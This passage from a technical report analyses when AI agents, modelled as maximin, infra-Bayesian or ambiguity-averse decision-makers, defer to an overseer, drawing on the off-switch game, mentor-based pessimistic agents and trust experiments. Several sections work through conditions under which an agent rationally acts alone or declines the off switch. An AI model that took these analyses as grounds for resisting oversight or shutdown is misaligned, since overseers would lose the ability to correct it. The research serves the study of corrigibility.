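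In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its beliefs, reduced the median regret of the agent with the wrong prior only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

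The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent takes the dangerous option. If those were the settings, the infra-Bayesian agent in a typical safe world learned which option had the higher reward but took the other one in 99 rounds out of 100. A Bayesian that knew which option had the higher reward would also avoid it if it gave a risky world a probability above 4 per cent. The simulation therefore shows that caution protects an agent whose prior gives too little probability to a risky world. It doesn't show that an agent needs imprecise beliefs to be cautious, since a Bayesian with even odds on a risky world would have behaved much the same.

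Aryal and colleagues restrict their agent to stateless problems with few hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. In a stateless problem, every round offers the same choice, and only what the agent has learned carries over. The loss of 1,000 is not a trap in the theorists' sense, because the agent can carry on as before in the next round. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret remains linear, so its average shortfall per round does not shrink, whereas it does under Kosoy's bounds.

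No task includes an overseer. The closest equivalent is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which puts a reward of 10 in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave another reward of 1 behind. The infra-Bayesian agent takes only the one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. But the agent knows the accuracy and the rewards from the start, so it has nothing to learn about the predictor. The trap bandit is closer to the problem of trust, if deferring corresponds to the option that usually gives more reward but might be disastrous. The simulated agent then has no weights that could shift towards safety, and it rarely takes the option that would show whether its suspicion was justified.

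## Decision and game models in which the agent must defer in order to learn

In the trap bandit, the cautious agent rarely took the option that would have shown whether its suspicion was justified. The same problem arises if an agent can observe an overseer's good faith only by deferring. An agent that begins by acting alone then gets no evidence and can keep its initial opinion forever, even if deferring once would have corrected it.

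### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose the agent faces the basic choice N times with the same overseer. Deferring always yields 1 if the overseer is benevolent and always yields 0 if not, so one trial settles the question. Acting alone yields 0.6 and reveals nothing. The agent can defer once and continue only if the result is good. If p is the probability of benevolence, this plan changes the agent's expected total, compared with always acting alone, by

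0.4pN − 0.6(1 − p).

The expression increases with p, so a maximin agent that evaluates whole plans uses the lowest p in its credal set.

| Lowest probability of benevolence | Rounds needed to make a trial worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 149 |
| 0.001 | 1,499 |
| 0 | Never |

So the maximin rule alone does not prevent an agent from trying. An agent that considers only the current round will not try unless its lowest p is above 0.6. An agent with a vacuous prior will not try however many rounds remain, because in its worst case it gives up 0.6 by trying and gains nothing.

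### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call the state in which such an agent gets stuck a self-confirming equilibrium. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) defines it by two conditions. The agent's action must have the highest one-period value given its belief, and the belief must be correct about what the agent observes when it takes that action, though it may be wrong about everything else. Acting alone meets both conditions for a suspicious agent with a benevolent overseer. It yields the 0.6 that the agent expected, and the agent sees nothing that contradicts its belief that deferring would have been worse.

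Their agent has a single prior μ over models θ, but it dislikes not knowing which model is true. If R(a, θ) is the expected payoff of action a under model θ, the agent values the action at

φ⁻¹( sum over θ of μ(θ) φ(R(a, θ)) ).

When φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. A concave φ gives more weight to the models under which the action does badly, and the maximin rule is the limiting case. One of their choices for φ is −e^(−λu), where a higher λ means greater aversion to ambiguity. In the overseer problem, an agent that looks one round ahead acts alone if its probability that the overseer is benevolent is below a threshold, which is 0.6 for λ close to 0, 0.71 for λ = 1, 0.88 for λ = 3, and 0.998 for λ = 10.

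Battigalli and other co-authors proved in 2015 that greater ambiguity aversion can enlarge the set of self-confirming actions but never shrinks it. An agent in equilibrium knows the odds of the action it keeps taking but not those of the alternatives, so the alternatives become less attractive as its ambiguity aversion rises. The 2019 paper adds that the set stays the same if only one action has odds that the agent does not know. This applies to the overseer problem, where deferring is the only such action. Even an agent with no aversion to ambiguity can get stuck acting alone if it starts with a low enough probability of benevolence. Greater aversion therefore adds no new self-confirming action here, but it widens the range of beliefs under which the agent keeps acting alone.

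Ambiguity aversion also makes the agent more likely to end up in what Battigalli and colleagues call a certainty trap, a resting point where the agent wrongly sticks to the familiar action. They prove that, with one ambiguous action, an ambiguity-averse agent settles down at least as fast as a neutral agent with the same prior. If the averse agent eventually settles on the objectively best action, so does the neutral one, but the neutral agent can settle on it when the averse one does not.

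One of their examples is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. The agent may bet on black or yellow, and it learns only whether it won. It thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. With λ = 1 and a moderate concern for the future, it is rational to bet on yellow once and switch permanently to black after a loss. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, this agent has a one-in-three chance of losing its only trial and never finding out that yellow is the better bet. In the same case, a sufficiently averse agent bets on black from the start and is certain to miss the better bet.

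Ambiguity aversion can help an agent learn when several actions are ambiguous. In another example, an aggressive bet pays 10 or 0, a cautious bet pays 5 in a good world and 4 in a bad one, and not betting pays 4.2. The agent gives each world a probability of one half. The aggressive bet pays 10 nine times out of ten in the good world and one time in ten in the bad world. A neutral agent that looks one round ahead bets aggressively. In the good world, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing its first bet, after which it never bets again. A moderately averse agent makes the cautious bet, learns from the payoff which world it is in, and bets aggressively from then on if the world is good. Caution helps here because the safer bet is also more informative.

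These results depend on a theorem that the agent's actions and beliefs converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability 1, however patient the agent is. The agent must observe its payoffs and anticipate its own later choices, and at least one of its models must eventually predict what it observes as well as the truth does. The theorem also assumes that the agent's actions cannot affect future conditions. It therefore applies to an agent that meets a new overseer from a large, stable population each time, but not to an agent with a single overseer who adapts to it. The model approaches the maximin rule only in the limit, but Battigalli and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Li, which used sets of priors and a maximin rule, reached compatible conclusions about experimentation.

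### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent can be cautious in its own actions and still ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a learner that does this. It has a prior over a countable list of world-models and another over a list of policies that its mentor might follow. In each round it decides as follows:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed fraction β, such as 0.95.
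2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models. Let Y be that value.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

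The agent judges its own plans by the worst case but judges the mentor by a randomly drawn model, so it sometimes defers even when its worst-case estimate favors acting alone. For example, its own best plan might be worth 0.6 in the worst case, while models under which the mentor would achieve 1 have a total weight of 0.01. If the random threshold Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, it falls below the 0.4 gap between these values one time in five, so the agent defers in about one round in 500. A maximin agent that looked only one round ahead would never defer here.

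The main performance theorem concerns value, which here means the discounted average of future rewards. With probability 1,

lim inf of (value of the agent's own policy − value of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to 0. In one example it does better, because the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

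A second theorem concerns safety. Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a particular catastrophe. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The number c compares that weight with the weight of a model that matches the truth until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. As long as the agent keeps this second model in view, it prefers any action that avoids E, or asks the mentor if no action looks safe. Nobody has to describe E to the agent in advance, but the agent's list of models must be rich enough to include this one. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee needs a β of 0.99999. A period in which the mentor chooses every action can reduce this by raising the weight of the true model before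 the agent takes over.

The theorems guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor, so they do not assume that the mentor is good. They do assume that the mentor's policy is on the agent's list and depends only on the history that the agent also sees. The agent can take any action the mentor can, so it needs the mentor as a demonstrator and can later copy what worked. The theorems would not cover an overseer who knew something the agent could never observe, or who could do something the agent could not.

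The rule for deferring also never considers the worst that the mentor might do. If a hostile mentor ruined the agent's prospects in an early round, the performance theorem would still hold, because it compares what the two policies can achieve from the current position. The safety theorem likewise rules out only catastrophes caused by the agent, so its practical value depends on the mentor not causing them either. Cohen and Hutter must also assume that the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They give no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and the agent requires too much computation to run unless its list of models is very simple.

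### The off-switch game when people make mistakes

In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers because only the human knows the value U of the planned action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a single probability distribution over U, but a credal set over U would not have made it less willing to wait. Under every distribution, waiting for a human who always chooses well is at least as good as acting at once or switching off, so its worst-case value is at least as high as theirs. The robot has a reason not to wait only if it doubts that the human will choose well.

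Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot with good reason for such doubt to a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler could not judge a problem with its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model a fallible human as one who occasionally makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of errors. Let r₊ be the probability that the human permits a good action and r₋ the probability that she stops a bad one. Waiting is then worth

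P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × E[U | U < 0].

Suppose, as in the running example, that the action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so acting at once is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.8r₊ − 0.2(1 − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the human decides correctly when the action is good and when it is bad. If both equal r, waiting is worth r − 0.2, so the robot waits only if r is above 0.8. A maximin robot waits only if its lowest value for r is above 0.8. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the robot must see nine correct decisions in a row to reach that level, and it sees the human's decisions only if it asks for them.

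The robot loses by waiting only if the human blocks good actions. If she permits everything, the outcome is the same as if the robot had acted at once. It should wait when 0.2r₋ is greater than 0.8(1 − r₊), that is, when the harm she would prevent exceeds the benefit she would wrongly refuse. In this example, even a human who stops every bad action must permit more than three quarters of the good ones for waiting to be worthwhile. An overseer who wants this robot's trust therefore gains more by avoiding needless vetoes than by catching every mistake.

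### Messages, noise and incomparable options

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns what the human wants. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here the human sends a list of comparisons, for example which she prefers among risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate her utility function and proposes a new recipe in place of the best one she knows. It can cook the new recipe at once, do nothing or let her decide. Her choices are noisy, so she sometimes picks the recipe she likes less, mostly when she likes the two almost equally.

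| | Robot certain of her preferences | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Human never errs** | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Human sometimes errs** | Deferring is never optimal | The answer depends on the amounts of noise and uncertainty |

Their formula illustrates the last case. Suppose the robot expects the new recipe to be better by 0.6, and the noise in the human's judgement of each recipe has a standard deviation of 1. If the robot is certain of the 0.6, it values deferring at only 0.40. It defers if the standard deviation of its own estimate is above about 1. More comparisons reduce that uncertainty, so a robot that learns more about the human's preferences will tend to defer less. Evidence that she chooses well would make it defer more, but the robot already knows how noisy her choices are. A maximin robot with a credal set over the noise would instead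 plan for the noisiest human in the set.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 robots, each of which received 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that used only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that used any of three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty made similar decisions and sometimes deferred. If asking the human carries a utility penalty, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even to a human who never errs. In the previous example, waiting for such a human was worth 0.8 and acting at once was worth 0.6, so a penalty above 0.2 would stop the robot from asking.

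Incomparability can arise because the human may be unable to tell two close options apart and may return both. Deferring then has two values, one for each option, and Benavoli and colleagues subtract a small penalty for imprecision from each. Suppose a robot can cook a new recipe worth 0.6 or an old one worth 0.5, and the penalty is 0.05. Deferring has the values 0.55 and 0.45, so a robot that knows these values does better to cook the new recipe at once, for 0.6. A robot that is uncertain must decide which of the two values to use. Under a demanding criterion, it defers if the lower value is at least as good as the best alternative. Under a permissive one, it defers if the higher value is.

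The other source is a human with several utility functions, such as one for taste and one for health. The robot can then rank two actions only when one is better according to every utility function. No action dominates deferring to a human who never errs, but when no action dominates all the others, the robot cannot tell which to choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect greater uncertainty about several utilities to make the robot defer more often, though they do not prove this.

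The human in this game has no reason to deceive the robot, apart from special cases caused by her own noise, because the robot tries to maximise her utility. This argument for honesty fails in the overseer problem, because the overseer may be ill-disposed and want something that the agent does not want to provide. The game also has only one round and gives the robot a precise prior. Benavoli and colleagues leave a repeated version to later work.

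### How far distrust depends on the maximin rule

Other decision rules for credal sets evaluate deferring to the overseer differently. With a vacuous prior and a single choice, the maximin rule favours acting alone, which has a worst-case payoff of 0.6, compared with 0 for deferring. Minimax regret also favours acting alone, because the maximum regret is 0.4 for acting alone (if the overseer is benevolent) and 0.6 for deferring (if the overseer is ill-disposed).

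The Hurwicz rule values each option at a weighted average of its best and worst expected values. With a weight of h on the best case, deferring is worth h, so the agent defers if h is above 0.6. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Deferring is best if the probability of benevolence is above 0.6, and acting alone is best if it is below 0.6, so the agent may do either. Maximality rules out an option only if another is better under every distribution in the set, so it also permits both here.

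The table shows when each rule leads the agent to defer in the basic version of the problem, where the agent can watch good acts without giving anything up.

| Rule | Prior 0 to 1 | Prior 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never | After 4 good acts |
| Minimax regret | Never | After 2 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.5 on the best case | Never | After 2 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.7 on the best case | At once | At once |
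| E-admissibility | Always permitted, never required | Always permitted, required after 4 |

Belief inertia keeps the range at 0 to 1, so no rule in the first column responds to the evidence. Changing the rule can make the agent defer, but the agent still learns nothing. The maximin agent stays suspicious, and the Hurwicz agent with a weight of 0.7 would keep deferring even after a hundred bad acts, provided a benevolent overseer could have produced them.

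The decision rule has fairly little effect on whether the agent distrusts the overseer in a single choice, but it matters more when the agent must defer in order to learn. In the repeated problem, one trial reveals the overseer's character. If the agent never defers, its regret with a benevolent overseer is 0.4 per round. If it defers once and stops after a bad result, its total regret is at most 0.6. An agent that minimises its maximum regret therefore makes the trial if there are at least two rounds, even with a vacuous prior. A Hurwicz agent with the same prior and weight h on the best case makes the trial when 0.4hN exceeds 0.6(1 − h), where N is the number of rounds, so any positive h is enough if N is large. Only the maximin agent never makes the trial, because it considers only the worst case.

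### What an overseer can do

An overseer can give the agent the same evidence whether or not it defers. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their convergence theorem, an agent that gets the same information whatever it does eventually settles on the objectively best action. An overseer could let the agent watch how the overseer treats other agents that defer, or show what the overseer would have done in each case the agent handled alone. Such demonstrations help only if the agent can verify them and they reflect how the overseer would behave with real power over this agent.

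An ambiguity-averse agent may decline even very cheap evidence. In another of the urn examples, the agent can pay a tiny fee to see a ball's colour, and its best plan is to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow. But after seeing a yellow ball, it would still find that bet too uncertain and choose black, so an agent that foresees this does not pay. An overseer may therefore need to offer enough evidence at once to change the agent's decision, or help the agent commit to acting on what it sees.

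The agent risks less when it learns from trials with low stakes. If the lowest probability of benevolence is 0.01, a trial at full stakes is worthwhile only if at least 148 rounds follow it. At a tenth of the stakes, 15 rounds are enough. This assumes that an overseer's conduct when stakes are low predicts its conduct when they are high. A mimic would exploit this assumption by behaving well until the stakes rose.

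The agent can limit that danger by raising the stakes gradually. At stake k, it gains 0.4k from a good result and loses 0.6k from a betrayal, compared with acting alone. If each stake is at most five thirds of the one before, earlier gains offset enough of the loss from a betrayal to keep the agent's total loss within 0.6 times the first stake. Starting at a hundredth of the full stake, the agent can reach the full stake in the eleventh round and never be more than 0.006 worse off than if it had always acted alone. The limit holds for a mimic too, provided that gains and losses add up across rounds and deferring is not a trap.

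A maximin agent with a vacuous prior would still refuse, because a possible loss of 0.006 is worse than no loss. The overseer can remove this last obstacle by depositing slightly more than 0.006 with a third party, who pays it to the agent after a betrayal. The gradual plan then beats acting alone in every case, so the agent defers without having learned anything about the overseer's character.

For a single choice at full stakes, the guarantee has to be larger. If q is the lower probability of benevolence, a payment of g after bad faith makes deferring worthwhile when

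g > (0.6 − q) / (1 − q).

With a vacuous prior, the guarantee g must exceed 0.6. For the agent whose prior ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it must exceed 0.56 before any good acts, 0.42 after two and 0.24 after three. A benevolent overseer never has to pay, so the guarantee costs it little. However, the agent must be able to recognise bad faith and must trust whoever holds the deposit. If the lower probability of payment is only 0.8, a promise of 0.7 is worth 0.56 in the worst case, which is below the 0.6 threshold for an agent with a vacuous prior.

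An overseer can also make a sacrifice that an ill-disposed one would be reluctant to make. Suppose every benevolent overseer would make it, and an ill-disposed one would do so with probability at most x. If the agent's lowest starting probability of benevolence is 0.1, one such act is enough to convince it when x is below about 0.07. If the lowest probability is 0.01, x must be below about 0.007, and with a vacuous prior the sacrifice must be impossible for an ill-disposed overseer. The same sacrifice is less convincing when the agent has more to hand over, because an ill-disposed overseer could recover the loss through a later betrayal.

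## Experiments on how people learn under ambiguity

Economists and psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people behave as the models predict when they must rely on strangers, urns with unknown contents or doubtful messages. Nobody asked the participants to use the maximin rule, and many of them did not dislike ambiguity. They usually played for small sums, and their partners and sources could affect only their earnings from the session. The results are therefore evidence about whether the models describe people, but they cannot settle what a maximin agent would do, because that follows from the mathematics.

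### Relying on an unknown partner

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, recruited 182 people for a trust game and analysed the data from 162 of them. The first player could choose €10 for each player or leave the division to an unknown partner. The partner could then give both players €15, give the first player €10 and keep €18, or give the first player €8 and keep €22.

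A maximin agent with a vacuous prior would take the sure €10, because the partner might leave it with €8. In the experiment, 54 per cent of participants trusted their partner. Of the partners, 22 per cent chose the equal division, 25 per cent the middle one and 53 per cent the selfish one, so trusting was worth almost exactly €10 on average.

People may refuse to trust because they expect selfishness or because they dislike not knowing the odds. To separate these reasons, Li and colleagues offered bets on what the partner would do. For each of the three divisions, and for each pair of them, they found the known chance of winning €15 that a participant considered as good as winning €15 if the partner chose that way. If m₁ is a participant's average answer for single divisions and m₂ the average for pairs, then

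ambiguity aversion = 1 − m₁ − m₂,

insensitivity = 1 − 3(m₂ − m₁).

The aversion and insensitivity indices are both 0 for a precise Bayesian. Insensitivity measures how much a person treats likely and unlikely events alike. For a maximin agent, the aversion index equals the average width of its probability intervals for the three divisions, so a vacuous prior would give an index of 1. The median participant's aversion index was 0, and the highest was 0.58.

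Median insensitivity was 0.16 and median aversion was 0. A maximin agent cannot have both scores, because it has zero aversion only if its probability intervals have no width, which makes it a precise Bayesian with zero insensitivity as well. The two medians fit the Hurwicz rule better, with equal weights on the best and worst cases and about 16 per cent of belief left imprecise.

A one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion was still associated with a fall of 8 percentage points in the predicted probability of trusting. The same increase in optimism about the partner was associated with a rise of 26 points for someone with no insensitivity, but only 15 points for someone with an insensitivity score of 0.34. The payoffs help to explain why aversion mattered less than belief. The median participant thought the three divisions equally likely, which gives trusting an expected payoff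 of €11. A maximin agent that put some of its weight on those odds, and allowed any odds for the rest, would trust unless the rest exceeded one third.

Insensitivity could mean that an overseer's long record improves a person's opinion of the overseer without changing whether the person defers. But the game had only one round, so these figures compare people with different beliefs and do not show how anyone responded to evidence.

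Participants started with expectations about their partners. They tended to expect others to choose the same division, equal or selfish, that they had chosen when they played the partner's role. Such a prior gives a person a starting point, but it is accurate only to the extent that other people are similar to them.

How averse someone is to ambiguity in experiments with urns may be a poor guide to how they treat an unknown person. Li and colleagues report that Corcos and co-authors (2012), who measured ambiguity aversion with Ellsberg's urns, found that more averse people trusted more. Li and colleagues measured it with bets on the partner's choice and found the opposite.

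### Experience with a single urn

Marinacci's theorem implies that ambiguity about an urn of fixed composition disappears as an agent sees more draws. Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) tested this indirectly in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*. Savage's sure-thing principle says that if two options pay the same amount in some event, changing that amount for both should not change which option a person prefers. A maximin agent can violate this principle. If people's violations come from ambiguity, the violations should become rarer as people learn about the urn.

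Participants bet repeatedly on an urn with an unknown proportion of coloured balls. One group saw the ball drawn after each bet, while the control group could only think about the problem. Nicholls and colleagues expected violations to fall more in the first group, but found that thought alone reduced violations and observing the draws did not.

One explanation is that the participants' ambiguity persisted, and *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* presents a model that allows for this. Another is that ambiguity never caused the violations. An earlier version of *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* favoured prospect theory, under which people can depart from expected utility even when they know every probability. If so, participants could have learned what was in the urn and kept choosing as before. Counting violations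 cannot distinguish these explanations, but measuring matching probabilities after every few draws might.

If ambiguity about an overseer's reliability persists, more evidence of the same kind may not help people trust the overseer. If people instead weigh known probabilities in an unusual way, they may refuse to defer even after learning exactly how reliable the overseer is.

### Messages that may be true or reversed

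Member-by-member conditioning predicts dilation when an agent hears a message from a source that might systematically lie. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested this with 91 Princeton undergraduates, of whom they analysed 89. Participants priced a bet that paid $20 if they correctly named the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls in each of two colours. They then priced a similar bet after a computer sent them a message about the ball. The computer drew a chip from a bag of unknown composition and reported the ball's true colour if the chip was one colour and the wrong colour if it was the other. Participants had to click on the reported colour before continuing.

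Suppose a participant thinks the chance that a message is true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Either message widens the probability of each colour from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8. A risk-neutral maximin agent would lower its price from $10 to $4. The maximum likelihood rule gives the same prediction, because every distribution in the set gives each message a probability of one half.

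The table compares the predictions with how the price changed after the message. Participants count as ambiguity-averse if they priced a bet on an urn with known contents higher than the same bet on an urn with unknown contents.

| | Ambiguity-averse (35 people) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity-seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted change** | Fall | None | Rise |
| Price fell | 31% | 3% | 12% |
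| Price stayed the same | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Price rose | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Median change | $0 | $0 | +$1 |

The median ambiguity-averse participant priced the unknown urn $2.50 below the known one. If these participants had viewed the bag of chips the same way as the unknown urn, the message should have lowered their prices by about as much, but most did not change their prices. When Shishkin and Ortoleva asked them what the message was worth, 37 per cent would have paid to avoid it, but 51 per cent valued it at about zero. The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023), reports the same main finding.

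This contradicts the maximin model with member-by-member conditioning where its prediction is sharpest. One explanation is that people make a plan before the message and keep to it. A maximin agent's best plan is to name the same colour whatever the message, which is worth half the prize. An infra-Bayesian agent that uses the payoffs of its own best plan would therefore leave its price unchanged, as most of the ambiguity-averse participants did. But Shishkin and Ortoleva mention two tests that are more direct, by Dominiak and co-authors (2012) and Bleichrodt and co-authors (2018), and both support consequentialism more than dynamic consistency. That is evidence against the idea that people generally let unrealized payoffs guide them.

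The other explanation is that people choose to ignore messages that could only leave them less certain. In this experiment, ignoring the message did them little harm, because it was useless to anyone who thought it equally likely to be true or false. The same habit would be harmful with an overseer whose warnings were usually right.

Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, also found no dilation, but their test was less clean. They asked 66 Japanese students to price a bet on a draw from an urn of unknown composition, and then a bet on a second draw after imagining the colour of the first. If an agent is 90 per cent confident that the draws are like independent tosses of a fair coin and allows any probabilities for the remaining 10 per cent, its range of probabilities for winning should widen from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59.

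Only 17 of the students were ambiguity-averse to begin with. The students who valued the unknown urn least, relative to a known one, tended to raise their prices most after the imagined draw, which is the reverse of the prediction. Random error could produce some of this pattern, since a student who named too low a price for the first bet by chance would seem both averse to ambiguity and encouraged by the draw. More than half of the students also gave different prices for the two imagined colours, so they apparently thought the first draw was informative about the second. In a follow-up with real draws, Wada and Kato again saw no dilation in the prices, although more students said they felt confused after the second draw than after the first.

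*Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports that ambiguous language had a significant effect on participants who were proficient at Bayesian updating, whereas other experiments have found that people disregard unclear messages. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that the design could not test dilation, because the messages were not symmetric and one of the three was informative. Still, the result suggests that some people who seem immune to ambiguous messages may not update much on any message.

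### Signals of known direction but unknown strength

An agent may know that a good act is evidence of benevolence without knowing how strong the evidence is. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, created such uncertainty with two urns. The first contained ten balls, equally likely to be nine red and one black or one red and nine black. Participants chose a colour to bet on and stated the known chance of winning that they valued as much as the bet. They then repeated both steps for each possible colour of a ball from the second urn.

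The second urn had the contents of the first plus equal numbers of red and black balls. In the control group, the experimenters added five of each. In the other group, they added either none or 45 of each, and the participants did not know how likely each option was. A ball of the chosen colour was always good news, but it was strong evidence if there were no extra balls and very weak if there were 90.

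| Assumption about the second urn | Bet's value after good news | After bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balls added | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 45 of each colour added | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Even odds on the two cases | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Maximin with member-by-member conditioning | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

A precise Bayesian's values after good news and after bad news always average to the original value here. The maximin agent's average is lower because it treats good news as weak and bad news as strong. This is not dilation, since even the worst-case value after good news is above one half.

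Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed the 129 who switched at most once in each list of choices and did not value good news below bad. The share of participants who passed the averaging test to within 2.5 percentage points was 50 per cent with signals of known strength and 32 per cent with ambiguous signals. With ambiguous signals, the average fell, as the maximin model predicts, for 32 per cent of participants (up from 20 per cent) and rose for 36 per cent (up from 30 per cent). Ambiguity therefore changed how people updated, but fewer than a third of those who faced it deviated in the predicted direction.

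The reactions to bad news fit the model even less well. A maximin agent should overreact and value the bet at 0.18, but 64 of the 69 participants with ambiguous signals valued it above 0.32, the value for a Bayesian who considers the two cases equally likely. After good news, most valued it below the Bayesian's 0.68. Both reactions would make sense if people assumed that a signal they could not interpret was weak, although that belief alone would leave the average unchanged. If people treat an overseer's acts in the same way, uncertainty about what the acts mean will slow the growth of both trust and distrust. The pattern may not be general. Shishkin and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Liang in which people underreacted to uncertain information more when the news was good than when it was bad.

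Some apparent aversion to ambiguity may be difficulty with probabilities that come in stages. The first bet had a one in two chance of winning, and about half of the participants valued it accordingly. Among these people, 16 of 32 passed the averaging test with ambiguous signals, compared with 6 of 37 among the rest. The gap was just as clear in the control group, where nothing was ambiguous and 21 of 30 passed, compared with 9 of 30 among the rest.

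### Learning which sources to trust

The experiment closest to the overseer problem does not measure ambiguity attitudes at all. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked participants to judge repeatedly which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. Before each choice they saw how many of a news station's five experts endorsed blue. They knew that stations might be more or less informative, or biased, but had to find out which were which:

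- **The helpful station's** experts endorsed the better policy 75 per cent of the time.
- **The random station's** experts endorsed each policy half the time.
- **The opposite station's** experts endorsed the better policy only 25 per cent of the time.
- **The blue-biased station's** experts endorsed blue 90 per cent of the time when blue was better, and half the time when green was.

A listener who knows how the opposite station operates can learn as much from it as from the helpful one by reversing its reports. The biased station is harder to interpret. If three of its five experts endorse blue, a Bayesian who knows the bias should give green a probability of 0.81, because more of the experts would usually have endorsed blue if it were a good policy.

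In one version of the task, participants found out the right answer after every choice. They generally came to respond to the stations as a Bayesian learner would, and the trust they reported in each station reflected what they had learned. So people who can check a source's reports can learn whether to trust it. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent can stop dilation by comparing an overseer's past reports with outcomes.

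Participants also began with a prior that the stations were helpful, whereas a maximin agent starts from its most suspicious distribution. The participants' prior helps them when sources are mostly honest but exposes them to early mistakes when they are not. A mimic would benefit from this prior, but none of the stations changed its behaviour as a mimic might.

In the other version, participants received only noisy feedback about the right answer. Piatti and his co-authors' theorem on hidden states implies that a near-ignorant agent might have learned nothing from such feedback. The participants still learned, which suggests that they did not start from near-ignorance, but they struggled to detect the biased station. Schulz and colleagues fitted a precise Bayesian model to this learning, with nine adjustable parameters for each person's prior and habits. A good fit from a model this flexible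 does not show that people's beliefs are precise, and a learner with a narrow credal set could have made many of the same choices.
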